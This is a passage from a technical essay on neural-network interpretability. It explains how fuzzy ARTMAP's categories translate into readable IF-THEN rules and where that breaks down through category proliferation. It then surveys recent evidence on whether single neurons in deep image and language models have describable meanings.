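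At a vigilance of 0.8, the category fails and the network resets it. The other category has a match of 0.55, so it fails too. An unused category then takes the input, and its weights become (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4). The new category's lower and upper limits are equal for each input feature, so its box is a single point.

The match test limits the size of a category's box. Carpenter and Grossberg (1993), in *A Neural Network Architecture for Autonomous Learning, Recognition, and Prediction*, define that size as the box's width plus its height and show that with two features it can never exceed 2(1 − ρ). In the example, the stretched box would have a size of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The limit is 0.6 at a vigilance of 0.7 and 0.4 at a vigilance of 0.8, so the category passed in the first case and failed in the second. A reader who knows the vigilance therefore knows the maximum size of any category before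 looking at the weights. The limit applies to the total, so one range can be wide if the others are narrow. A feature whose range runs from 0 to 1 excludes nothing, so a reader can omit it from the description.

Weights in fuzzy ART never increase, so category boxes never shrink. A description of a category may become too narrow as the network learns more, but it will not become wrong about the inputs it already covered. This makes explanations easier to keep up to date.

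This reading of the weights depends on fast learning. With β at 0.5, the third weight in the example would fall only to 0.55 and the upper limit would move to 0.45, so the box would leave out the input that the category had just learned. Its limits would still be readable numbers, but they would no longer be the lowest and highest values in the data.

### From boxes to predictions

A box only describes a group of inputs. Fuzzy ARTMAP adds predictions by joining two ART networks, one for the inputs and one for the outcomes. A set of connections called the map field links each input category to an outcome. Under fast learning, each link is permanent once made.

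Suppose the two features are a patient's age and the severity of her symptoms, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the stretched box from the example leads to the outcome "long stay in hospital". The weights then translate into a rule:

IF age is between 0.2 and 0.5 AND severity is between 0.5 and 0.7, THEN predict a long stay.

During training, the network sometimes makes a wrong prediction. Say the next patient has an age of 0.3 and a severity of 0.6, well inside the box, but goes home early. The category wins with a match of 0.75 and predicts a long stay. The error makes the map field raise the input network's vigilance to just above 0.75. The category now fails the match test, and the search continues. In this case, an unused category takes the input and becomes a point at (0.3, 0.6), linked to "short stay". Vigilance returns to its starting value for the next patient.

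This procedure, called match tracking, raises vigilance only as far as necessary and only for one input, so categories stay as broad as the data allow. Raising vigilance permanently would also have prevented the error, but it would have forced every later category to be narrow. The resulting rules take a form that a doctor might well use to describe what she knows. Carpenter and Grossberg write that typical databases produce a few broad rules that cover many cases, along with more specific rules for exceptions.

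The exceptional patient lies in two boxes with opposite predictions, and the choice formula determines which one applies. For any input inside a box, the smaller of each input-weight pair is always the weight, so the choice value is |w|/(α + |w|). With α at 0.01, this is about 0.993 for the large box, whose weights add up to 1.5, and 0.995 for the point, whose weights add up to 2, so the network uses the point's prediction. The rule about long stays therefore holds only for patients who don't also fall in a smaller box with the opposite prediction.

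The network also makes predictions for inputs outside every box. A patient with an age of 0.55 and a severity of 0.6 falls outside the rule's range, but the long-stay category still has the highest choice value and so determines the prediction. Carpenter and Grossberg say the rules "completely characterize the decisions of the system". This is true if each rule's condition is that its category wins the competition, but not quite true if the condition is just the two ranges. To predict the output in every case, a reader needs the list of boxes and the choice formula. This is still far less than a reader would need for most neural networks, since the same short formula applies to every box.

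Carpenter and Grossberg tested the method on a problem simple enough that the boxes can be drawn. The network had to classify points in a square as inside or outside a circle covering half the area. After one pass through 100 examples, fuzzy ARTMAP had formed 12 categories and classified 88.6% of new points correctly. Each category has four weights for its box and one for its prediction, so the network had 60 learned numbers. With 100,000 examples it reached 98.0%, using 121 categories, and this growth in the number of categories becomes a serious difficulty with harder data. They cite earlier work in which backpropagation networks reached about 90% after 5,000 passes through their examples. The comparison shows how fast ARTMAP learns, but not that it is more accurate, because the researcher had stopped training the backpropagation networks once they got 90% of their training examples right.

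The boxes in this test have clear meanings, and the network actually uses them. But the shortest correct explanation of the task is "inside the circle", and no part of the network represents a circle. Instead, the network covers the round area with large rectangles in the middle and small ones near the edge. A person would recognise the circle at once in a plot of these boxes, but might not after reading them as 121 separate rules. Fuzzy ART's rules can only be ranges of the original features, so it needs more of them when the true region has another shape.

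### What the activations add

For any one input, the activations show which category won, and so which rule applied. They also show the critical feature pattern.

In the example of the patient with a fever, a cough and a rash, the weights alone show only that the category's expected symptoms are fever, cough and headache. The activations after matching show that fever and cough supported the decision in this case and that the network left out the rash. A doctor who thinks the rash is the most important symptom would have a good reason to distrust the prediction, but she could not have learned this from the prediction alone.

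In fuzzy ART, the critical feature pattern is I ∧ w, the bottom row of the earlier table. For an input inside the box, this pattern is identical to the weights, so Grossberg's remark that it can explain what a category has learned is literally true here. But every patient in the box produces the same pattern, so it adds nothing about an individual patient beyond which box she is in. For an input outside the box, the pattern also shows which features are out of range and by how much. In the table, the third entry is 0.5 where the weight was 0.6, which shows that this input was too high on feature 1 by 0.1 and acceptable on feature 2.

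Some questions about a single response need more than this pattern. If a patient asks why the network predicted a long stay rather than a short one, the pattern is not enough because it describes only the winning category. Answering her requires comparing the choice values of both categories, which is not hard because the network computes each value as a single fraction. But that answer comes from the competition between the categories, which took place before the expectation had any effect.

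### Diabetes, mushrooms and DNA

A network trained on medical records tends to form too many categories for anyone to read, and limits such as 0.4137 make its rules awkward. *Rule Extraction, Fuzzy ARTMAP, and Medical Databases* (1993), by Gail Carpenter and Ah-Hwee Tan, describes a two-step way round these problems. The first step, pruning, gives each category a confidence score and removes those below a chosen threshold. Categories score low if they are of little use or often wrong. The second step rounds the remaining weights to a few fixed levels.

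Suppose the levels are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The weights of the long-stay category, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3), round to (0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25). The rule now covers ages from 0.25 to 0.5 and severities from 0.5 to 0.75, which a person could describe as "age low to medium, severity medium to high". But rounding also moves some cases into or out of the box. A patient with an age of 0.22 and a severity of 0.6 was inside the old box but is outside the new one.

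Carpenter and Tan tried the method on the Pima Indian Diabetes database, a standard test in which a program diagnoses diabetes from health records. Pruned networks about a third of the original size predicted better than the full ones. Many of the removed categories probably reflected chance patterns in the training data. Rounding then made the rules understandable and reduced accuracy on new patients only slightly.

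These results support Grossberg's claim, since in this case the shorter account was also the more accurate one. The final rules describe the network left after pruning and rounding, so they are only an approximation if a clinic keeps the original network for predictions and shows its doctors the simplified rules. The easy remedy is to make predictions with the smaller network, so that the rules match what the system does. On the diabetes data, this would have caused no loss of accuracy before rounding and little after it.

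The two researchers later applied the method to two tasks, classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous and recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell begins to copy a gene. They compared fuzzy ARTMAP with several other methods, including a backpropagation network, a decision tree and a method that classifies each case by its nearest neighbours in the data. They concluded that their rules were compact and comprehensible, and compared well with those of the alternatives in accuracy and complexity.

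The mushroom result is the least impressive of the three because the task is so easy that any method that produces readable rules should do well on it. *Mushroom Database*, a set of notes on the data, includes simple rules contributed by Wlodek Duch. Under one of them, a mushroom is poisonous unless it smells of almond or anise or has no smell, and this rule alone is 98.52% accurate. Adding three more rules raises the accuracy to 100%, using only six of the 22 recorded properties.

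The DNA comparison is more informative because it included rules taken from backpropagation networks. One of the rival methods, NofM, looks for rules that apply when at least N of M conditions are true. Tan (1997), in *Cascade ARTMAP*, reports that the rules from an extended version of ARTMAP were more accurate and "much cleaner" than NofM rules from a backpropagation network called KBANN. But KBANN did yield rules, so a network without built-in categories can still produce an account that people can read. The two kinds of network differ in how much work the translation takes and how much it loses. In fuzzy ARTMAP, each category already holds the limits of a rule. With a backpropagation network, someone has to search for combinations of inputs that switch a unit on, and there are soon too many to check without shortcuts.

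Rules can also be turned into weights, and Tan's version of ARTMAP accepts rules before training begins. Suppose a doctor knows that patients with an age between 0.6 and 0.8 and a severity between 0.1 and 0.3 go home early. The weights for this rule are (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7), and a user can add them to the network as a new category linked to "short stay". Training can then refine the rule. Fuzzy ARTMAP therefore passes Gurushankar and Grover's test, which requires producing a new behaviour with few changes, as long as the behaviour can be described by a range for each input.

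ARTMAP's readable rules did not seem to make it less accurate than other methods of its time. Carpenter and Grossberg report that it got 91% of cases right on a medical database, compared with 60% for a statistical method, and scored 96% on a letter recognition test, compared with 82% for a genetic algorithm. These comparisons date from 1993, so none involves a modern deep network.

### The case against deep learning

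Grossberg thinks deep learning has none of these advantages. In the title of a talk at IJCNN (2023), a neural network conference, he wrote that "Adaptive Resonance Theory is Explainable" and that deep learning and any AI based on it are not. He supports this in his 2020 article with a list of 17 differences between ART and backpropagation that he drew up in 1988, most of which concern learning. Elsewhere in the article, he writes that backpropagation and deep learning "do not compute STM activation patterns", which bears more directly on explanation.

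Taken literally, this claim is false, because short-term memory (STM) traces are activations, and every deep network computes activations. In the same article, Grossberg reprints a diagram of backpropagation in which units add up weighted signals and pass on the result.

He describes deep networks as "feedforward adaptive filters", meaning that signals pass through the weights only from input to output. In context, he is denying that these networks use activations the way ART does. In ART, a category's expectation travels back to the feature layer, where the network compares it with the input and keeps only the features that agree. Units in the same layer compete, and a poor match can make the network reject its first choice of category. An ordinary feedforward network does none of this. When h2 comes on in the small network, no other part checks whether the current input resembles those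 that h2 responded to in the past.

If an input resembles nothing in an ART network's memory and vigilance is high enough, every trained category fails the test. Only an unused category remains, and it has no prediction attached. A plain feedforward network uses the same arithmetic to produce an answer for any input, however strange. The ART match also gives the user a number that measures how well the input fits the rule. These are good reasons to prefer ART for some purposes, but they help users judge when to trust an answer more than they explain what produced it.

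Much of the rest of Grossberg's case is about forgetting. In backpropagation all inputs pass through the same weights, so learning something new can damage what the network has already learned, sometimes suddenly. He calls this catastrophic forgetting and illustrates it with ART itself. In a simulation, a small ART network received four patterns, repeated in the order A, B, C, A, D. With its expectations removed, the network put A in one category the first time it appeared in each round and in another the second time. With the expectations restored, A kept its category. Nothing else differed between the two networks, so the experiment is good evidence that matching keeps categories stable.

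Engineers can reduce forgetting in deep networks, for example by slowing changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Grossberg compares these fixes to the epicycles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's model of the solar system. Even if the comparison is fair, it does not show that deep networks are unexplainable. A network whose weights stay fixed while it answers cannot forget anything, and people can study it for as long as they like. Forgetting matters for explanation when a network keeps learning in use, because further learning might make a correct explanation of the network wrong.

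Grossberg offers little evidence for the claim that nobody knows the basis of a deep network's predictions. He quotes the announcement of the journal issue in which his article appeared, which says that AI researchers flag deep learning for its "black-box problem", but he does not examine a deep network to see whether its weights and activations have meanings. Another speaker on the 2023 panel, Paulo Lisboa, argued that a statistical method can rewrite any black-box classifier for tabular data as a sum of functions with fewer variables each. The hospital records in Grossberg's example are tabular. If Lisboa is right, the contrast between ART and deep learning is weakest in the applications where ART's rules look most useful.

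In 2025 Grossberg acknowledged that transformers, the networks behind chatbots, use "a form of attention", but said that they are feedforward and that their attention differs from ART's matching. Both points are correct for a single pass through the network. When a transformer processes a word, it calculates how much information to take from each word available to it. These shares add up to 1, so a larger share for one word leaves less for the others. This is a kind of competition, although Grossberg said in 2020 that deep learning lacks competition. But the network does not compare the result with a stored expectation or try another interpretation after a mismatch. It does have a different kind of loop when it writes text, because each new word becomes part of the input for the next pass.

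Grossberg is therefore right that deep networks lack the matching process that gives ART's categories their meanings, but a unit's activation can have a meaning without that process. Unit h1 in the nine-weight network has no expectation and does not compete with other units, yet it counts the inputs that are on. Researchers have to examine the neurons of a large deep network to find out whether their activations also have meanings.

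## When adaptive resonance networks become hard to read

Each category in fuzzy ARTMAP translates into one rule, so a network with more categories has more rules to read. The network usually needs a manageable number of categories on clean data with few inputs, but on noisy or complicated data it may form hundreds or thousands, many covering only one or two training examples. ART researchers call this category proliferation. In *MicroARTMAP*, a 2000 conference paper, Gómez Sánchez, Dimitriadis and colleagues warned that a person may hardly be able to interpret so many rules, and that the network would then lose one of its most interesting properties.

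### Why match tracking creates small categories

Much of the difficulty in reading these networks comes from match tracking, which raises vigilance after a wrong prediction. In the hospital example, a broad category predicts a long stay for patients with an age of 0.2 to 0.5 and a severity of 0.5 to 0.7. A second category, a single point at (0.3, 0.6), represents the exceptional patient who went home early. Another patient, with an age of 0.35 and a severity of 0.6, also goes home early. The network selects the broad category first and predicts wrongly, so match tracking raises vigilance above that category's match of 0.75 and rules it out. The second category has a match of 0.975, so it passes and expands to cover ages from 0.3 to 0.35. Match tracking has worked well so far, because one rule now covers both patients who went home early.

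The next patient has an age of 0.32, a severity of 0.6 and a long stay. Her data point lies inside both boxes. The small box has the higher choice value, so the network wrongly predicts a short stay, and this error raises vigilance to just above 0.975. The broad category predicts the right outcome, but its match is only 0.75, so it fails the vigilance test. The network then creates a new category for her alone.

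*μARTMAP* (Gómez-Sánchez, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2002) explains why the network rejects a correct rule. If the network had accepted it, the same patient would have led to the same error the next time. With the higher vigilance, whichever category learns the patient will also win when she returns. That is useful if she belongs to a real group of exceptions. If her case is a fluke, or someone mistyped her age, the network has gained a rule it will almost never use. Brito da Silva and colleagues describe this as trading generalisation for specificity to reduce errors on the training data.

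A little noise can make fuzzy ARTMAP form many more categories than a task needs. In one of the tests in *MicroARTMAP*, a small square of one class sits inside a large square of another, so two box-shaped categories can solve the task perfectly. Fuzzy ARTMAP formed an average of 6.7 categories from 1,000 training points. When Gómez Sánchez and colleagues added small random errors to the points' positions, the average rose to 16.7.

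Overlapping classes are worse, because no box in the shared region can classify every case in it correctly. Granger, Henniges and colleagues (2009), in *Match Tracking Strategies for Fuzzy ARTMAP Neural Networks*, used two classes that overlap so much that the best possible classifier gets 13% of cases wrong. The best boundary between them is a straight line, but given 10,000 training points, fuzzy ARTMAP formed about 1,250 categories. It got 21% of new cases wrong, a higher error than it had with far less data. In the extreme case, two patients have identical records but different outcomes, and training may never finish because every pass through the data adds another copy of the same category.

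Extra inputs cause trouble because a box includes corners where the network may have seen no data, and these corners take up more of the box as inputs are added. A round cluster fills 79% of the box that just encloses it in two dimensions, but only about 0.25% in ten. The network has no evidence for its predictions in the rest of the box, and any example of another class that falls there triggers match tracking. Gómez-Sánchez and colleagues tested this with a ball inside a cube, in one to ten dimensions, always with 1,000 training points. Both the error and the number of categories grew as they added dimensions.

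### Fewer boxes, and what they cost

μARTMAP does not raise vigilance after a wrong prediction and can let a category contain a few examples with the wrong outcome. After a pass through the training data, it measures how well the categories predict the outcomes overall. If they don't predict well enough, it deletes the category that contributes most to the uncertainty and covers the same region with smaller ones.

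In the circle-in-a-square problem, no finite set of boxes can reproduce the curved boundary exactly. Fuzzy ARTMAP is designed to classify every training point correctly, so it keeps adding small boxes along the edge that barely improve its accuracy. With 1,000 training points, it used an average of 24.3 categories and had an error of 5.4%, while μARTMAP used 7.1 and had an error of 6.2%. In the simplest solution, one category covers the outside and the others describe the circle, so a person can understand it as a general rule with half a dozen exceptions.

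Gómez-Sánchez and colleagues then turned to capital letters that people had written on digitising tablets, with 2,106 samples for training and 2,092 for testing. Software cut each letter into strokes and described every stroke with 11 numbers, including its length, its curvature and its position. One more number gave the proportions of the whole letter. Fuzzy ARTMAP needed about ten rules per letter. μARTMAP needed about four, and was slightly less accurate. (A prediction counted as correct if the right letter was among the network's first two guesses, since a dictionary could later choose between them.)

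Some of these rules are justified, because people write the same letter in different ways and an accurate description of "A" may need several. Still, four rules per letter makes about 100 rules, and each rule for a four-stroke letter has up to 45 ranges. The experiment measured how many rules there were and how well they predicted, but not whether anyone could follow them. μARTMAP also has to go back over its training data, so it loses some of the ability to learn from each example as it arrives, which Grossberg counts among ART's main strengths.

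Other versions of ART use fewer categories by defining a category differently. In Gaussian ARTMAP, a category is a bell-shaped region with a centre and a spread. In distributed ARTMAP, several categories can together represent one input. Gómez-Sánchez and colleagues consider both unsuitable for extracting IF-THEN rules, because the weights no longer mark the sides of a box. That judgement may be a little too strict for Gaussian ARTMAP, since "age around 0.4, give or take 0.1" is a readable description. Distributed categories are a more serious problem for readability, because when many categories contribute to a prediction, no single rule accounts for it.

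Carpenter and Milenova trace category proliferation to winner-take-all competition combined with noise and fast learning. Networks trained by backpropagation spread each input over many units, which makes them compact and tolerant of noise. ART's design, in which each category corresponds to one rule, makes the weights readable but also makes the network large on difficult data.

Could engineers simply remove match tracking? The network would then create a new category after any wrong prediction, without searching for a better existing one. Anagnostopoulos and Georgiopoulos (2003), in *Putting the utility of Match Tracking in Fuzzy ARTMAP training*, found that such networks were of reasonable size and predicted new cases better. Granger and colleagues found this kind of improvement only for overlapping classes, and even there the network needed more categories:

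| Task | Training points per category, with match tracking | Without | Error, with match tracking | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | 8 | 4.8 | 21.2% | 16.2% |
| Circle in a square | 107 | 14 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 237 | 2.7 | 5.8% | 32.8% |

Removing match tracking made the rules harder to read on all three tasks. Melton et al. (2025), in *An Extensive Analysis of Match-Tracking Methods for ARTMAP*, compared five methods of match tracking. One reduced the time and storage needed by up to a factor of ten but lost some accuracy, and none was the most accurate in every case. The right method therefore depends on the data, and users have to find it by trial.

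### Heart patients and hand-made inputs

Carpenter and Milenova (2000), in *ART Neural Networks for Medical Data Analysis and Fast Distributed Learning*, describe a case much like the ones Grossberg has in mind. The data came from 3,068 people whom doctors at six New England emergency departments had considered for admission to a coronary care unit. Each record had 309 variables: 32 clinical variables, such as age and medication; 199 raw measurements from an electrocardiogram (ECG); and 78 variables that researchers had derived from the ECG. The network had to predict which patients had a heart problem that required hospital care (15.7% did). An adapted ARTMAP compared favourably with logistic regression and decision trees.

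A box over 309 variables has 618 limits, so the team had to select variables. It also added a new method to estimate how much each variable affected the predictions, which goes beyond reading rules out of the weights. Carpenter and Milenova judged an ARTMAP network "much easier to analyze and interpret than a standard backpropagation network", though this is expert opinion with no measurement to support it. They also wrote that the many inputs and categories continued to make it difficult to extract rules and visualise the network's structure. This admission is somewhat more credible because Carpenter helped to invent fuzzy ARTMAP.

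One group of derived variables records whether an abnormality, such as a raised section of the heartbeat trace, appears in a particular ECG lead. If no neighbouring lead shows the same abnormality, it is treated as noise and the variable is set to 0. Carpenter and Milenova point out that logistic regression looks simple on these data partly because researchers had laboriously built such complexity into its inputs.

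In ARTMAP's rules, too, a condition like "abnormality present in this lead" is short because somebody worked out beforehand what should count as present. I think that is legitimate, since the derivation is written down in terms a cardiologist knows.

 It does mean that the rules owe part of their clarity to the people who prepared the inputs.

### Rules about pixels

In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) trained fuzzy ARTMAP on raw images, without such preparation. They used the 60,000 images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the brightness of all 784 pixels as inputs. At a vigilance of 0.9, the network formed about 56,000 categories, almost one per image, and classified about 95% of new digits correctly.

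The limit on box size explains most of this. With 784 inputs and a vigilance of 0.9, the ranges in a category can add up to at most 784 × 0.1, or about 78. Two images can therefore share a category only if they differ by no more than the equivalent of 78 pixels changing from black to white. Two people's sevens can easily differ by more, and so can a seven and a copy shifted slightly to the side.

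Lower vigilance allows wider boxes, but they are no more informative. The diagonal of a seven crosses a given pixel in some images and misses it in others, so after a few examples that pixel's range runs from dark to light and excludes nothing. The ranges that stay narrow are mostly for pixels where no seven had ink, so a person reading them would learn little about what a seven looks like.

When a category has learned a single image, the network can also display that image to show the user what the new digit resembled. This explanation is faithful because that category won the competition. However, it explains only one prediction and gives no general account of what the network has learned.

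Better inputs seem to help a great deal. The digits in Granger and colleagues' table had 132 designed features describing their hollows, outlines and surfaces, and fuzzy ARTMAP needed only about 220 categories for 52,760 digits. The comparison is loose, since the images were different and vigilance started at 0. But a range for a designed feature at least describes something about the digit's shape.

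Cairns and colleagues also found a problem with the match score, which measures how well an input fits the winning category. On another set of digits, ordinary images had an average match score of 0.997 and images altered to cause errors averaged 0.987, so a low score was a useful warning. After further training on altered images, the order reversed, with 0.968 for ordinary images and 0.983 for altered ones. The score still correctly measured how well an image fit its category, but it was no longer a guide to whether the prediction was right.

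### Smaller rule sets and newer designs

The usual remedy for category proliferation is pruning, which even improved accuracy on the diabetes data in *Rule Extraction, Fuzzy ARTMAP, and Medical Databases*. But pruning also changes the model. Without the category for the patient with an age of 0.32, the network again predicts a short stay for her. If the small short-stay box is removed too, the broad rule applies to every patient in that box. The broad rule is worded the same after pruning, but it determines the prediction for a different set of patients.

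Even if a clinic makes its predictions with the pruned network, pruning may delete a rare exception that a doctor would have wanted to know about, because it favours categories that the network uses often. And if the network keeps learning, it can form new small categories, so someone has to prune it again. Grossberg's claim that people can read the rules at any stage of learning is then true only of the longer, unpruned list.

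A related method outside ART shows how much boxes can be simplified. *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks* (Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk, 2025) also classifies with boxes, which it calls hyperblocks. The program drops a range from a box if no training example of another class would then fall inside, and it deletes boxes whose examples larger boxes already cover. On breast cancer data with nine measurements, an earlier hyperblock model used 339 ranges and was 97.7% accurate, while the simplified one used about 28 and was 96.6% accurate. Its largest box held 93% of the benign cases with four ranges, which a doctor could check quickly.

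After simplification, the network needed 749 pixel ranges to tell twos from sevens, down from about 76,000, and its accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.9%. With all ten digits, 1.43 million ranges remained, or more than 500 per box. The full simplification would have taken too much computing, so Snyder and colleagues applied part of it only to the edges of the images. The boxes covered only 70% of the test images, and a vote among similar training examples decided the rest. People can still trace every decision, which Snyder and colleagues argue is not true of a deep network, but the trace for one digit may consist of hundreds of statements about single pixels. The method works very well for a few meaningful measurements, but it has not made decisions about raw images readable.

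Kamran, Aleman and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable one-class feature extraction by adaptive resonance for anomaly detection*, avoid proliferation by not using multiple categories. Their network checks radiotherapy plans and learns only from acceptable ones. It stores one typical value for each feature and drops any feature that varies too much between plans. A new plan's score is the sum of its deviations from the stored values. If the stored value for a machine setting is 0.4 and the new plan has 0.7, that setting adds 0.3 to the score.

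Users can therefore trace a high score to particular features, even though the prostate plans had 2,697 of them. For example, five of the unacceptable plans deviated strongly in their machine settings, so a clinician would know to check those first. The readable score reached 0.78 for breast plans and 0.86 for prostate plans, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Passing the deviations to a second network raised the best results only slightly, to 0.81 and 0.87, and the score could no longer be traced to single features. However, the method suits tasks like this one, where good plans are similar, because a single memory cannot represent several distinct kinds. The tests also measured how well the network detected bad plans, not whether clinicians corrected them faster.

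*Deep ARTMAP* (Melton, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2025) stacks several ART modules so that each category in one module divides into narrower categories in the next. For example, the word "bird" might divide into pictures of different species, and each picture into recordings of songs. A reader could start with the broad categories and look at the finer ones only where necessary, which might make a large network easier to explore. The paper presents the design and its algorithm without experiments, so this is only a possibility.

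Each module in Deep ARTMAP can also receive a different transformation of the data, and the transformation can be any function, including a deep network. With a deep network, the sides of a box would be limits on the network's activations, so the rule would be only as interpretable as those activations.

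## Whether single neurons in deep networks have a meaning

Unlike an ART network, a deep network is not designed with units reserved for particular groups of inputs. To test the second premise on a deep network, researchers have to examine its neurons and see whether anyone can describe in words what they do.

From about 2020, many interpretability researchers believed that attempts to find a meaning for single neurons would usually fail. Several studies from 2026 found that such attempts succeed much more often, at least in the models they examined. Researchers have since disagreed about the evidence and about what it takes for a neuron to have a meaning.

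### The neuron for cats and cars

Much of the older case came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that its most famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic, and its weights are as hard to interpret as its activations. If a later neuron has a large positive weight from the cat-and-car neuron, the weight alone doesn't show whether cat faces or car fronts count as evidence for what the later neuron detects.

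Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped build this case. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. They found almost no neurons in the network's last layer that were easy to interpret.

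Early results for language models were worse. In a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, a rater scored neurons on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Another 2023 project, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

### Three features in two numbers

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. It can do this by representing each feature as a direction, or particular combination of activations, instead of giving it its own neuron.

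Take two units and three features, A, B and C. On a graph with one unit's activation along each axis, the three features can point in directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only A is present, the two activations are 1 and 0. When A and B are both present, their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87). A later unit can detect a feature by using that feature's coordinates as its weights. To detect B, it multiplies the first activation by −0.5 and the second by 0.87, then adds the results. If only A is present, the sum is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0.

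| Features present | The two activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | A = 1 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | B = 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | A = 0.5, B = 0.5 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

When two units represent three features, a feature that occurs alone comes through perfectly, but two at once come through at half strength and all three cancel out. How well this works therefore depends on how often features occur together. If the features occur independently and each is present in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000. If each is present half the time, two or more coincide in half of all inputs and the scheme is useless. Thousands of units allow far more directions that are almost at right angles, so a network could represent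 many rare features with little interference.

Neither of the two storing units has a meaning of its own. The second unit rises for B and falls for C, and a value of 0 could mean that no features are present, only A is, or all three are. Superposition would also make the mixture in each neuron uninformative, a worry Cammarata describes as a knot. The network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so a neuron shared by cats and cars would reveal almost nothing about how the network treats either. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features.

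However, a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Suppose two features have the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both units respond to both features, but there are only as many features as units, and the features don't interfere. A neuron may also look like a mixture because the observer lacks the right concept. A commenter on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gave the example of entropy. Entropy rises in various situations, such as when two separated gases mix, so someone who had never heard of it might decide that a unit tracking it was polysemantic.

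### Second thoughts about the image network

Cammarata now thinks something like this happened with the original evidence. He calls his October 2026 essay a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he went back to InceptionV1 and concluded that the famous neuron was detecting a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

Cammarata also rejects the old interpretation of the car-and-dog circuit. If the network had stored the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read that combination, just as the units in the example read B out of two activations. He reports that no later neuron reads it. He adds that this was the only such circuit he and his colleagues ever showed, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another.

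His experiments with retrained networks are better evidence than these reinterpretations, because superposition and its rival predict different results. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways other engineers had devised to help deep layers learn, but kept the network's size and training data the same. In the last layer, where he and his colleagues had once found almost nothing they could interpret, 99–100% of neurons were now easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons causes unrelated things to share one, the small versions should instead have had many neurons that responded to unrelated things.

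The modified network's readable neurons show that the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1 were avoidable, but because it is a different network, they do not show what those neurons meant. To investigate that, Cammarata retrained the original architecture and tracked the least legible neurons he could find. He reports that they came to respond to features related to those they already detected, not to arbitrary new ones.

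Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. In one case, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the fully trained neuron would probably call it polysemantic. The idea could be used to explain too much, since a determined reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. But researchers can test a proposed chain by checking whether its intermediate steps appear in order during training. It therefore matters that Cammarata watched neurons develop instead of examining them only after training.

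### What a neuron does in a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for each possible next token.

Each layer contains a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each neuron uses the residual stream to compute an activation, which can change from token to token. It then multiplies its output vector, a fixed list of weights, by that activation and adds the result back to the stream.

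Many recent models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums instead of one:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smoother relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to 0. If the gate is 5 and the other sum, "up", is 2, the activation is about 10. If up is −2, the activation is about −10, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. If the gate is −5, the activation is close to 0 in both cases. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active in two ways, which Cammarata calls its poles.

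### How few neurons a task needs

Nine months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features as the parts of a circuit. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and a simple grammatical task. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The test had four kinds of sentence, including harder ones such as "The secretaries near the cars", where another plural noun comes between the subject and the verb.

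For each kind, Arora and colleagues took 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the preference for the right verb, kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all the others to their average activation. Then they checked the result on 40 new pairs, using two measures:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

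completeness = (model without circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term measures how strongly the right verb is preferred, and "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. Suppose the preference for "are" is 4 points in the whole model and 0 when every unit is at its average. If the preference is 3.8 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95. If it is 0.2 without the circuit, completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better.

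About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, and neurons did as well as sparse autoencoder features in circuits of the same size. Tests on two of Google's Gemma 2 models supported the result.

Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders partly because the comparisons used the entries of the MLP's combined output instead of the activations of its neurons. A single active neuron changes nearly every entry of that output, so a circuit made of entries needs many of them to preserve one neuron's effect. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. This method relies on an approximation of the model, but Arora and colleagues ran the final tests on the model itself.

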